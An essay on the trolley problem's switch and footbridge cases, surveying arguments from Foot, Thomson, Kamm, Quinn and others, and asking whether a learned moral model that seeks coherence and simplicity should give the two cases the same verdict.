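# The switch and footbridge cases: should a learner that seeks coherence treat them alike?

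## The two cases and the choice they set a learner

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about two ways to save five people, each of which kills one other person. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man, and the only way to save the five is to push him into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley but kill him. In both cases, one person dies if the bystander acts and five die otherwise, but most people judge that the bystander may divert the trolley and may not push the man. Philosophers have debated this pair of verdicts, "the split" for short, for about fifty years.

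The difference between the two verdicts also raises a difficulty for anyone who trains a computer model on human moral judgments. Many training methods reward a model for fitting its examples with a few general rules, so different verdicts on cases with the same death counts can look like an error in the examples. Philosophers were disputing whether the difference is an error long before such models existed.

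### From Foot's tram to Thomson's footbridge

The puzzle began as an aside in a paper about abortion, Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. She compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime. The judge doesn't know who committed it and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person would die instead of five. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one man and that most of us would be appalled at the framing, and she thought this difference needed explaining.

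The doctrine of double effect already offered one explanation. It holds that harm intended as a means is harder to justify than equal harm foreseen as a side effect. The judge would be using the innocent man's death as a means, while the driver would only foresee the workman's. Foot had once found the arguments for this doctrine conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred to distinguish the duty not to injure people from the weaker duty to aid them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure one man to aid others. Foot therefore wrote that it is "not inconsistent" to judge the two cases differently.

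Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, made it harder in *The Trolley Problem* (1985) by having the driver faint and giving the decision to a passer-by at a switch. A driver who does nothing kills five people with his trolley, whereas a passer-by who does nothing merely lets them die. Thomson thought the passer-by may throw the switch. If so, it is sometimes permissible to kill one person rather than let five die, and Foot's explanation no longer covers the case.

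The footbridge case is also Thomson's. Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, traces it to a paper Thomson published in 1976. A reader might attribute the verdict on Foot's judge to the corruption of justice, or the verdict on a murderous surgeon to medical duty. The footbridge case has the advantage of ruling out such explanations, because the person deciding whether to push is a stranger with no special role.

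Thomson's evidence for the verdicts was informal. Everybody she had asked said that the driver may turn the trolley and that the person on the bridge may not push. For the bystander at the switch, she offered her own feeling and granted that some people are uneasy about it. In later surveys, clear majorities said that turning the trolley is permissible and pushing is not, but the answers were never unanimous.

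The name "trolley problem" has also changed meaning, as Kamm (2013) points out in *Who Turned the Trolley?*. Thomson first used it for the contrast between the driver and a surgeon who kills a healthy patient for organs that will save five others. She later reserved it for the contrast between the switch and the footbridge. So a philosopher who claims to have solved the trolley problem may have solved it for a different pair of cases.

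### Three claims that cannot all be true

Approving of diversion and condemning the push is not a contradiction, because the verdicts concern different acts. People approve of surgery and condemn stabbing without any strain. To get a contradiction out of the split, someone has to add a claim:

- Diverting the trolley in the switch case is permissible.
- Pushing the man in the footbridge case is impermissible.
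- No morally relevant difference separates the two acts (the equivalence claim).

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. Schmidt (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium Without Principles*, gives the general pattern: one act is right, another is wrong, and the two are morally equivalent, meaning that no non-moral difference between them bears on their rightness or wrongness. Strictly, the contradiction also needs universalizability, the principle that acts alike in every relevant respect have the same moral status. Hardly anyone in this debate wants to give up that principle, so one of the three claims has to be rejected.

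A person who gives up the verdict against pushing treats the two cases alike by approving of both acts. Act consequentialists do this because they hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and they count more survivors as the better outcome. The same principle also applies to the case of the surgeon and the healthy patient, so anyone who accepts it has to revise several firm verdicts, not only the one against pushing.

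A learner that treats both cases as prohibited gives up the permission to divert the trolley. Thomson adopted this position in a 2008 paper, more than two decades after defending the bystander. Kamm traces the reversal partly to a variant in which the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. Thomson argued that someone who wants to do a good deed, and could bear the sacrifice it requires, may not impose that sacrifice on another person instead. She extended this restriction to the bystander who cannot turn the trolley onto himself. Foot's driver may still divert the trolley, since he would otherwise kill the five.

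The remaining option is to deny the equivalence claim and keep the different verdicts on the two cases. Thomson did this in 1985 by appealing to the rights of the man on the bridge, and Kamm does it by appealing to how the one person comes to be harmed.

The matching numbers are not enough to show that the cases are equivalent. One victim is on a bridge and the other on a track, the bystander touches only one of them, and only one victim's body stops the trolley. Calling the cases equivalent means claiming that none of these differences matters morally. That claim is itself a moral judgment, and it needs a defence as much as the judgments about the two cases do.

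In a learned model, though, a designer can build in the claim that the two cases are alike without anyone defending it. Suppose the designer describes each case to the model by two numbers, the deaths if the bystander acts and the deaths if he does not. Both cases then become the pair (1, 5). Any function from descriptions to verdicts must return the same verdict for the same description, so the model cannot give the two cases different verdicts. The designer has chosen to merge them before training starts.

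In Thomson's loop case, the side track rejoins the main track, so the five survive only because the trolley hits the one. According to Schmidt, people widely treat this case as equivalent to the switch case and not to the footbridge case. Schmidt then introduces a hybrid case, from a 2008 paper by Otsuka, that one might well find equivalent to both the loop and footbridge cases. Together, these judgments lead by small steps from the switch case to the footbridge case. Anyone who treats those two cases differently has to reject one of the steps and explain why that one fails.

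### Coherence and reflective equilibrium

A set of beliefs is consistent if its members do not contradict one another. Coherence, as defined in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, also requires some of the beliefs to support or explain others. The bare split between the verdicts is consistent but has little coherence, since neither verdict helps to explain the other. A learner can make it more coherent either by changing a verdict so that a single rule covers both cases, or by finding a principle that accounts for the difference, so a demand for coherence does not by itself favour treating the cases alike.

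Moral philosophers usually pursue coherence by a method John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes it as adjusting judgments and principles to each other in the light of relevant argument and theory. The method starts from considered judgments, which a person makes when well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. The person looks for principles that would explain these judgments, and when a principle and a judgment conflict, the person may revise either.

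How far starting judgments can be revised depends on the version of reflective equilibrium. In a narrow equilibrium they stay mostly in place, and the principles systematise them "in parsimonious fashion", as *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* puts it. A wide equilibrium also includes rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about people and society, and any starting judgment is open to revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of medical rationing. Many people begin by thinking that rationing by age is as bad as rationing by race. They may come to judge the two differently when they notice that everybody ages but nobody changes race, so a rule about age, applied over whole lives, need not treat one person worse than another.

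Some researchers want to apply the method to language models. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the belief that it is wrong to push a person off a bridge as an example of an initial judgment, which the method screens and may later revise.

Simplicity counts in this method, within limits. *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium* (Rechnitzer 2022) lists six conditions for a justified position. One is that the principles have theoretical virtues such as simplicity. Another is that the final judgments respect the ones the person started with, so that every change has a plausible argument behind it. Without that condition, a person could pick a very simple principle and discard every judgment that conflicts with it. Rechnitzer applies the conditions to Thomson's 2008 reversal and finds that consistency alone would not have justified it. The change became defensible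 only after Thomson had added verdicts on further cases that supported it.

### What a learned moral model does

Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, defines a moral model as something that takes descriptive facts about a case and predicts the moral facts. In her example, the input describes the trolley, the track and the people in the switch case, but not what the bystander ought to do. Powers has in mind models that philosophers build by hand. A learned model has the same form, but training sets its contents from many cases that people have judged. General-purpose language models absorb such judgments from their training text, and researchers now test them on trolley cases. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) uses seven wordings of the switch problem and four of the footbridge problem, partly because a prompt that merely mentions "the Trolley Problem" may elicit a trained default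 answer rather than reasoning about the trade-off.

Human judgments never cover every possible case, so a learner needs some basis for choosing among the rules that fit its examples. One such basis is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight in advance to rules that use fewer features or have a shorter description. "Coherence pressure" is a broader term for anything in a learner's objective or procedure that rewards bringing its verdicts under common principles.

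Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, prove that coherence and simplicity are closely connected. They measure the coherence of a set of answers by its joint probability, which is the probability of one answer, times the probability of the next given the first, and so on. An answer with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to write down, so the most predictable set also has the shortest description. Their learner scores a set of answers by its accuracy on the labelled examples minus a penalty that grows with description length. For a given description length, quadrupling the number of labelled examples halves the penalty, so simplicity matters most where human verdicts are scarce.

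Whether coherence favors treating the two cases alike depends on what the learner already finds predictable. Suppose a learner has accepted that diverting is permissible and, because the cases look alike to it, gives an 80 percent chance that pushing is permissible too. Approving of the push then takes about 0.3 bits to encode and condemning it takes about 2.3, so coherence favors treating the cases alike. If the learner has instead read a great deal of human writing about trolleys and gives an 80 percent chance that pushing is wrong, the two figures swap, and permitting the diversion but condemning the push becomes the more coherent pair of answers.

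### Two goals, and a hope about coherence

A learned moral model can be used to predict what people judge or to find out what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes describing a person's "moral grammar" from justifying it. A linguist who has worked out the rules behind someone's speech does not go on to ask whether that person should have had different rules, but in ethics that is the question people most want answered.

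If the goal is to predict people's judgments, the split between the two verdicts is part of the data. A model that approves of both acts will be wrong about most people's view of the footbridge, whether or not the equivalence claim is true. (A designer could instead aim to predict what people would judge after reflection, and then it matters whether reflection dissolves the split.) If the goal is to find out what is right, the verdicts are evidence that may be mistaken, and whether to merge the cases depends on the equivalence claim. If the claim is true, at least one of the verdicts is false and merging can correct it. Even then, the learner has to merge in the right direction, and the triad does not show which verdict to drop.

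Developers have some reason to hope for the repair. Human judgments contain plain errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003, revised 2018) reports that verdicts on hypothetical moral cases shift with the order of presentation, even among professional philosophers. If such errors are scattered while correct judgments fit together, a learner that looks for the most coherent set of judgments might become more reliable than the people who taught it. Something similar happens outside ethics. Qiu and colleagues start from the finding that language models can improve their own accuracy without outside labels, and that several such methods have matched training on correct answers. Their explanation is that the model already has the needed information from its original training, and that the improvement depends on that training closely approximating the process that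 generates the answers.

The condition is demanding when applied to ethics. Accuracy in the theorem means agreement with whatever process produces the labels. When people supply the labels, that process is human judgment, so the guarantee is about agreement with people. A learner could use it to overrule a careless annotator whose answers do not fit the general pattern, but it does not cover errors that are part of that pattern.

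A learner that seeks coherence can remove the influence of presentation order without losing anything of moral value, since nobody defends that influence. The switch and footbridge cases are a harder test because many philosophers defend judging them differently, and have continued to do so through decades of scrutiny meant to expose mistakes. More labels would not settle the matter, because a thousand more respondents would mostly judge the cases differently whether they were responding to a real moral difference or sharing an error.

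## Philosophical arguments that the cases differ

Anyone who thinks the two cases differ morally has to say what the difference is and why it matters. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, which, according to Kamm, they usually test by looking for counterexamples. One philosopher proposes a principle that gives the accepted verdicts on a few basic cases, and another invents a case where its verdict is hard to believe. They then revise the principle to fit that case and look for a new counterexample.

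Two variants matter most here, because a principle can separate the switch case from the footbridge case and still give an odd verdict on one of them. In the trapdoor case, the bystander on the bridge throws a switch that drops the heavy man onto the track, instead of pushing him. In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main one.

### Doing and allowing

The simplest candidate is the distinction between bringing about a harm (doing) and failing to prevent it (allowing). Foot analysed allowing, in the relevant sense, as declining to interrupt a sequence of events already under way. For example, someone who could feed an animal but does not feed it allows it to die. Inaction does not always count as allowing, since an actor who never turns up for a performance spoils it rather than allowing it to be spoiled.

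Foot thought ordinary morality gives the distinction great weight. Most of us allow strangers in distant countries to starve, and she thought there was something wrong with us for it, but sending them poisoned food would plainly be worse. She traced this to the difference between negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to aid them. She thought negative duties were stricter than even the strongest duties to aid, so a parent may not commit murder to feed their starving children. *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) later defended a similar priority on the basis of rights.

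The distinction between killing and letting die does not separate the switch case from the footbridge case. Throwing the switch kills the man on the side track, just as pushing kills the man on the bridge, and in both cases doing nothing lets five people die. If killing one person is always worse than letting five die, both acts are wrong, and a learner that applied this principle strictly would treat the cases alike by prohibiting both.

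Foot's driver has negative duties on both sides, so her rule does not require him to let the five die. She treated a shortage of medicine similarly, as a conflict between positive duties. If one patient needs the whole supply of a drug and five others need a fifth of it each, the doctors should save the five. The bystander at the switch has a negative duty to the one and a positive duty to the five, so Foot's rule requires him to leave the switch alone. Thomson rejected the rule in 1985 for this reason.

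One way to save the rule would be to deny that the driver and the bystander differ. Thomson noticed that it is awkward to say the driver would kill the five by just sitting there. She kept the distinction, but admitted that it is not easy to say what it is based on.

Foot's rule also seems to permit too much. Kamm imagines a driver who can stop his trolley only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man from a bridge into its path. Like Foot's driver, he has to choose between killing five and killing one, yet Kamm thinks he must not press the button. In a related example from Thomson, a surgeon has poisoned five patients and can save them only by killing a healthy man for his organs. If he does not operate, he will have killed five people instead of one, but he still must not operate.

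Thomson herself supplied an answer to the surgeon case for Foot's side. The surgeon has already poisoned the five, so his choice now is between killing one and letting five die. This answer does not help with Kamm's driver, whose trolley is running towards the five as he decides. If Kamm's verdict on the driver is right, it matters how an agent kills, not only whether he does.

### Double effect

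The doctrine of double effect concerns how a harm comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four traditional conditions for permitting an act with both a good and a bad effect. The act must be good or indifferent in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good effect must be important enough to justify the bad one.

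Thomson tests whether an agent uses someone by supposing that the person vanishes just before the agent acts. The bystander at the switch can still save the five, and nobody dies. The bystander on the bridge can no longer save them, because he needed the person's weight to stop the trolley. So the man on the side track dies as a side effect of the rescue, while the man on the bridge is the means to it. The test gives the same result for the trapdoor case as for the footbridge case.

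In Foot's main counterexample, hospital staff can save five patients by making a certain gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom they cannot move. His death does not help save the five, so it is a side effect, and the numbers match those in the switch case. Foot thought it would be wrong to make the gas. In Kamm's trolley version, a bomb stops the trolley and a piece of it kills a bystander. If these verdicts are right, double effect might explain why pushing is wrong, but it cannot by itself explain why diverting is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions absolutists about double effect who accept this and deny that the doctrine gives anyone permission to divert the trolley.

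Thomson's loop case counts against the other half of the explanation. Without the man on the loop, the turned trolley would come round and kill the five, so the bystander needs him as much as the bystander on the bridge needs the heavy man. Thomson still thought it permissible to turn the trolley, because she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

A defender of double effect can disagree with Thomson. She reported that some people feel more discomfort about the loop case than about the original, and the extra track does change whether the man's body plays a part in saving the five. Calling that difference trivial assumes that the doctrine is false.

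The defender could also borrow Kamm's distinction between acting in order to produce an effect and acting on condition that the effect will occur. On her account, the bystander turns the trolley because it is heading for five people. He would not turn it unless something were going to stop it from coming back, so he relies on the collision, but he does not aim at it. He would not be permitted to do anything extra to cause the collision, such as pushing the trolley further so that it reaches the man. One could dispute whether this puts the collision outside his intention, since his plan fails without it.

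The footbridge case raises the problem of closeness. The bystander who pushes the man needs his body to hit the trolley but does not need him to die, and would be glad if he survived. On a strict reading of what the bystander intends, the death is only a side effect of the collision. The doctrine of double effect then no longer condemns the push, which favors treating both cases as permissible.

Foot illustrated the problem with a party of cavers trapped behind a fat man, who is stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they intend only to blast him out of the cave and merely foresee his death, but she saw how hard it is to say when an effect is close enough to an agent's aim to count as part of it. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, observes that the traditional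 doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if intention is conceived narrowly enough. Philosophers have since made many proposals, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy none has clearly resolved the problem.

Quinn tried to avoid this problem by changing what the agent has to intend. In a second paper with the same main title, Quinn (1989) defends a doctrine that counts against what he calls direct agency, in which the agent deliberately involves someone in something because that involvement serves the agent's purpose, and the person is harmed at least partly as a result. The agent need not intend the harm.

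The man on the bridge fits this description, since the bystander involves him in a collision that saves the five and kills him. The man on the side track does not, because his presence serves no purpose for the bystander. Quinn's doctrine requires a larger benefit to justify harm through direct agency than to justify the same harm as a side effect, so pushing might be permissible if enough lives depended on it.

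Fischer, Ravizza and Copp argue in *Quinn on Double Effect* (1993) that the problem of closeness comes back. In their example, Jack wants Sam out of the library so that he can ask Mary for a date. He tells Sam a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunken driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack involved Sam in something for his own purposes, and Sam died as a result, but Jack is hardly the kind of agent the doctrine of double effect should single out.

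Quinn might answer that the harm must come from the same aspect of the involvement that served Jack's purpose. Sam's absence from the library served that purpose, but Sam died because of the drive. The same answer would excuse a terror bomber who needs civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders, since only the appearance of death serves her purpose, and she could in principle have produced it with special effects. Part of the problem with Jack's case is that he could not foresee the accident, and Fischer and colleagues go on to consider a version of the doctrine limited to foreseen harm.

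The footbridge case is easier to classify than either of their examples. The collision that stops the trolley also kills the man, so he is a victim of direct agency on both readings. Quinn's version therefore gives the usual verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases, even if nobody has found wording that works in every case.

People's judgments about intention may already contain their moral verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. A reader who says that he intended the workman's death, but that the bystander who saves five people only foresees a death, has let disapproval decide the question, because the causes and effects are arranged in the same way. A designer who trained a model on people's reports of what agents intend could therefore be training it on their moral verdicts. It would be safer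 to record whether the man's body stops the trolley, since approval does not affect the answer.

### Redirecting a threat

Thomson's 1985 proposal starts from the fact that the trolley will hurt somebody whatever the bystander does. She thought that a person's right to life ordinarily outweighs any gain in total welfare, so saving five people is not enough to justify killing one. But an agent who diverts a trolley takes something that already threatens five people and makes it threaten one instead. Thomson suggested that morality contains a "distributive exemption" for such acts, provided that the agent's means do not themselves infringe a stringent right of the one person.

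This accounts for the hospital cases that are difficult for double effect. Suppose a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and the staff can hold it up only by working a pump that sends lethal fumes into another patient's room. They may not use the pump, because the fumes are a new threat. But if fumes from the building next door are already drifting towards the five, the staff may deflect them towards the one. On this view, turning the trolley is also permissible in the loop case, as Thomson wanted, because the trolley is an existing threat and turning it onto another track infringes nobody's rights.

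The proposal's reason for ruling out the push is less obvious. The push also counts as redistribution, because it exposes the man on the bridge to the same trolley that was threatening the five. Thomson's answer depends on the condition about rights. Pushing someone off a footbridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto a track would not wrong the man there if it missed him.

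Thomson raised an objection to this herself. Suppose the heavy man is leaning on a low handrail and the bystander can make him fall by wobbling it. Wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights, yet she thought making him fall this way would be as wrong as shoving him. She replied that an agent's means include everything he must succeed in doing for the plan to work. The wobble saves the five only if it topples the man, and toppling him infringes his rights. The same reply covers the trapdoor case, where throwing the switch is innocent in itself but dropping the man infringes his rights.

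This wider notion of means is hard to reconcile with Thomson's verdict on the loop case. Throwing the switch in that case saves the five only if the trolley hits the man, and running someone over clearly infringes his rights. Thomson could answer that the means include only getting the trolley onto his track. She would then need to explain why later steps count as part of the means in the handrail case but not in the loop case.

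The condition about rights also leaves much to judgment. Some rights are too minor to matter, and Thomson was willing to agree that a bystander who needs the one man's nailfile to work the switch may borrow it without permission. Other rights are disputed. In a case from her 1976 paper, a mayor has set out picnic tables on a disused track and promised convalescents that no trolley will ever come that way. Thomson thought it obvious that the mayor may not turn a trolley onto a convalescent having lunch there, and was surprised that some people disagreed. She also admitted that it was not clear to her why redirecting burdens, and nothing else, should be exempt.

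Kamm thinks the idea of redirecting a threat is too narrow. She imagines the five sitting on a large turntable. A bystander cannot move the trolley, but he can turn the table to swing the five out of its way. Their arrival in the safe area will set off a rockslide that kills someone. The rocks are a new threat, yet Kamm judges that the bystander may turn the table.

Kamm's explanation depends on how the rescue is connected to the death. When the trolley turns away from the five, and nothing else threatens them, its moving away is their being safe, not a cause of their being safe later. Kamm calls this relation constitutive. Her principle of permissible harm allows an act when the greater good, some part of it, or something that constitutes it leads to the lesser harm. It forbids an act when a mere cause of the greater good directly does the harm, or when the harm is itself a mere cause of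 the greater good.

Kamm's principle permits turning the trolley in the switch case because the turn that kills the one also constitutes the five's safety. It forbids the killings in the footbridge and trapdoor cases because the man's fall causes the trolley to stop but does not itself constitute the five's safety. For the same reason, it forbids sending in a second trolley to knock the first off course if the second kills someone on the way. Kamm thinks the principle might permit turning the trolley in the loop case. The turn frees the five from the original threat, and the collision only prevents a new threat, created by the turn, from undoing the rescue.

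Kamm then gives a counterexample to her own principle. A trolley and a tractor are both heading for the five. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will kill one person on the side track and press a switch that stops the tractor. Surely he may turn it. But the tractor is still coming when the trolley turns, so turning the trolley does not constitute any part of the five's being saved. Kamm concedes that the principle as stated ties the removal of a threat too closely to the greater good. She then relies on a looser idea, that a death caused by removing a threat differs from a death caused by a tool for removing it.

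That looser idea still distinguishes the switch case from the footbridge case. The precise version is now complicated enough that critics could accuse it of overfitting, as Powers accuses normative ethics more generally.

### Thomson's reversal

In 2008 Thomson stopped trying to justify the bystander's diverting the trolley, arguing that people may not impose on others a sacrifice they would refuse to make themselves. She also argued that even if the bystander would gladly die for the five, the man on the side track has not agreed to die, and morality does not require him to agree. If these arguments succeed, diverting and pushing are both wrong for a bystander, so there is no difference in permissibility to explain.

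She also tried to explain why so many people, including her earlier self, had thought otherwise. She suggested that how abhorrent a killing seems depends on how drastic an assault it involves, and that a bystander who merely turns a trolley does not seem to assault anybody.

Kamm first replies that imposing a loss on someone can be permissible even when volunteering to bear it is not required. A government may draft a man who had no duty to enlist and would not have done so. A bystander may put up a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, though he would not have to put it up if the trolley would bounce towards him. Someone with a spare life preserver may throw it to five drowning people instead of to one, though he would be entitled to keep it if he needed it himself.

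In the life preserver case, the one person dies without having agreed to it, because of a choice made by someone who would not make the same sacrifice. Thomson's arguments seem to forbid this choice too. She could answer that the rescuer only lets him die, whereas the bystander at the switch kills. But then the difference between killing and letting die would by itself explain why the two cases differ, and her arguments about sacrifice and consent would add nothing.

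Kamm also doubts that a conclusion about three options carries over to a case with two. Perhaps a person who can choose between sacrificing himself and sacrificing someone else must treat the other as he treats himself. It would not follow that he has the same obligation when he cannot sacrifice himself at all. (Kamm in fact thinks that the bystander may turn the trolley onto the other person even when he could have turned it onto himself.)

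Thomson's reversal does not remove the need to distinguish ways of killing. She still held that the driver must turn his trolley, on the principle that a person must not kill five if he can kill one instead. Under this principle, the driver with the button must topple the man from the bridge. And if people approved of diversion because it merely turns a trolley, they should also approve of turning a second trolley that runs up onto the bridge and knocks the man off, but Kamm doubts that they would.

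Kamm does not think the case against the bystander is weak, though, and she offers an argument for it that she considers better than Thomson's. In her example, a trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block the only path by which he could reach and save five others. Kamm thinks he should turn it right, and so let five die to avoid killing one. She then has to explain why he may kill one to avoid letting five die in the switch case. She tentatively answers that people in the path of a trolley have a complaint about being hit, while people who merely lose optional help have no such complaint.

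These replies block Thomson's inference from the three-option case to a general prohibition. They do not show that diverting is permissible, so anyone who thinks killing is strictly worse than letting die can still hold that both acts are forbidden.

### Whether the difference should matter to the victim

Kamm accepts that a principle that matched everyone's verdicts would still need a defence. She says that once a principle fits the cases, the next task is to see whether it reflects anything of underlying moral significance.

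Treating the cases differently seems hard to justify from the victim's point of view. The man on the bridge and the man on the side track would both lose the rest of their lives. Neither seems to have a reason to care whether he dies by falling in front of a trolley or by having one turned towards him. He would not give up a day's wages to exchange one death for the other, and a friend who paid for the exchange would be doing him no favour. Yet if diverting the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is not, the difference is important enough that five people must die for the sake of it, which raises the question of whom it is so important to. One could answer that pushing wrongs the man and diverting does not, but that only repeats the verdict that needs explaining.

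Defenders of the distinction usually appeal to how people relate to each other rather than to how much they lose. Quinn argues that an agent who uses someone presumes that the person is available for his purposes, and that this presumption is offensive. Kamm suggests that a permissible diversion substitutes one potential victim for others, while toppling the man from the footbridge subordinates him to the five, and that this difference may rest on the status of persons.

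Such explanations can easily end up restating what they are meant to explain. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, makes that complaint about one rationale for the doctrine, and adds that the rationale would also make it wrong to benefit people as a means, which is absurd. Quinn's presumption is more specific because it identifies an attitude that a victim could resent. It will not move someone who does not care whether others regard him as available for use, but many people do care.

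A more practical defence appeals to the victim's chance of survival. Foot pointed out that in real life the man on the narrow track might find a foothold and survive, and the driver would not then kill him. Someone whose plan requires a victim's death, however, has to make sure the victim dies. Plans that use people may therefore be more dangerous in general, and a rule against them may save lives. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) raises the question of whether any intrinsic difference remains once such differences in probability are set aside.

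If none does, treating the cases differently is a good rule for ordinary life, but the difference doesn't matter in the stipulated cases, where both deaths are certain. A learner would then be right to give those cases the same verdict, but it would lose a useful rule if it did the same in real decisions.

### Personal force, and the principles compared

The push also involves personal force, because the agent's own muscles act directly on the victim. Experiments show that personal force affects people's verdicts, but few philosophers argue that it matters morally in itself. Thomson thought that wobbling the handrail was no better than shoving, and Kamm gave her driver a button because she rejects the view that only an "up close and personal" push is wrong. If dropping the man through a trapdoor is as bad as pushing him, the use of muscle cannot be what makes the push wrong.

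The table lists what each principle implies for a bystander, assuming that saving five lives justifies causing one death as a side effect but does not justify using someone. Several principles imply the usual verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases but differ on the trapdoor or the loop, so those two verdicts alone cannot establish which principle is right.

| Principle | Switch | Footbridge | Trapdoor | Loop |
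|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism: bring about the best outcome | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Killing one is worse than letting five die | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Double effect, if intending the collision counts as intending the death | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, unless the agent relies on the collision without intending it |
| Double effect, if the agent must strictly intend the death | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
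| Quinn's direct agency | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, if the agent turns the trolley so that it will hit the man |
| Thomson's 1985 account of redirected threats | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Kamm's principle of permissible harm | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Probably permits |
| No killing by personal force | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Permits |

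## Arguments from coherence and simplicity for one rule

Principles that give the usual verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases tend to become more complicated as philosophers test them on further cases. This may be because morality is complicated, or because some of the verdicts are mistaken and philosophers build the mistakes into their principles by trying to fit all of them. If some verdicts are mistaken, a simpler rule that treats the two cases alike could be more accurate, even though it contradicts one of the usual verdicts.

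### Moral judgments as noisy data

Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares ethics to fitting a curve to measurements. The points are intuitions about what to do in particular circumstances, and the curves are sets of moral principles. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point. A straight line will miss some, and a scientist who prefers it has to attribute those misses to measurement error.

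To compare curves, the scientist multiplies two numbers for each one. The first is how probable the measurements would be if the curve were true, given the errors she expects. The second is how plausible the curve seemed before she saw the measurements, which scientists usually set higher for simpler curves. Large errors make a real bend hard to tell from chance scatter, so the larger the errors she expects, the more she should prefer the simpler of two curves. Hanson concludes that someone who expects large errors in moral intuitions should likewise prefer simpler principles that depend less on context.

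Suppose someone is choosing between the rule "save the greater number" and the same rule with an exception for using a person as a means. She starts out thinking the first rule is four times as plausible because it is simpler. If intuitions about such cases are wrong 5 percent of the time, the usual footbridge verdict is 19 times as probable under the rule with the exception, so she should add the exception. If they are wrong 40 percent of the time, the verdict is only 1.5 times as probable under that rule, so she should keep the simpler one.

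Hanson was writing about health care, where he thought intuitions were especially unreliable. He advised relying on intuitions from other areas and extending the principles that fit them, which he wrote "might, but need not" lead to something as simple as utilitarianism. Likewise, someone who distrusts her intuitions about runaway trolleys may still trust her intuitions about ordinary assault, and a principle that fits those could imply that pushing the man is wrong.

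Beckstead (2013), in the thesis *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, adopts Hanson's framework and insists that it is more than an analogy. He gives three reasons to expect widespread error in moral judgment: past societies accepted practices that now seem absurd, psychologists have found many biases, and some of our firmest moral convictions contradict each other. He concludes that we should rely less on intuitions and more on what we had reason to believe before consulting them, which includes both general standards such as simplicity and hunches about which moral theories are likely to be true. Beckstead does not assume that the moral truth is simple, so someone with a hunch that morality is complicated would have to rely more on that hunch too.

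A defender of the footbridge verdict could reply that other verdicts support it, since a rule that approves of the push also has to approve of the trapdoor and of the surgeon who kills one patient to save five. Beckstead's answer to replies of this kind is that further cases add little if the same error affects all of them. Averaging many readings helps when a compass wobbles around north, but not when someone has set it to point in the wrong direction. The verdicts against the push, the trapdoor and the surgeon may similarly share one faulty source, but showing this requires evidence about their causes.

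Tolerance for a few misses also helps non-utilitarian theories. Beckstead gives the doctrine of double effect as an example of a theory that philosophers have rejected too quickly. Some gave it up mainly because of the loop case, but on this view one awkward case is not enough reason to reject a good theory.

### Discounting the intuitions most open to bias

Hanson and Beckstead both allow that some intuitions are more suspect than others. Huemer (2008) makes this central to his method in *Revisionary Intuitionism*. He thinks all moral knowledge rests on intuitions, but he would discount those that a bias could easily explain. He advises looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and distrusting intuitions that are peculiar to one culture, that favour behaviour useful for reproduction, or that favour oneself.

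Coherence matters because it can reveal the truth even when most of the evidence is false. Suppose a detective questions six witnesses to a robbery separately. Two give the same licence plate number and the other four give four different ones. At least four witnesses are wrong, but the number given twice is probably right, because two people are very unlikely to give the same wrong number by chance. The inference fails if the two have talked to each other, since one may have copied the other's mistake.

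Huemer's specific warnings do not obviously apply to the footbridge verdict, because people who condemn the push are not praising their own society or gaining anything for themselves. He is also more broadly suspicious of intuitions about concrete cases, because such cases tend to arouse stronger emotions than abstract principles do. But that suspicion would also cover the judgment that the bystander should turn the trolley, which Huemer lists as an intuition about a concrete case.

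Abstract principles have a weakness too, because people accept them by thinking of typical cases and can miss the exceptions. For example, the principle that an effect would not have happened without its cause seems obvious, but it fails when two assassins fire at the same man and one bullet arrives first. That bullet causes his death, but he would have died without it. "Do whatever has the best outcome" may be attractive for the same reason, but less so once people consider a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one for his organs.

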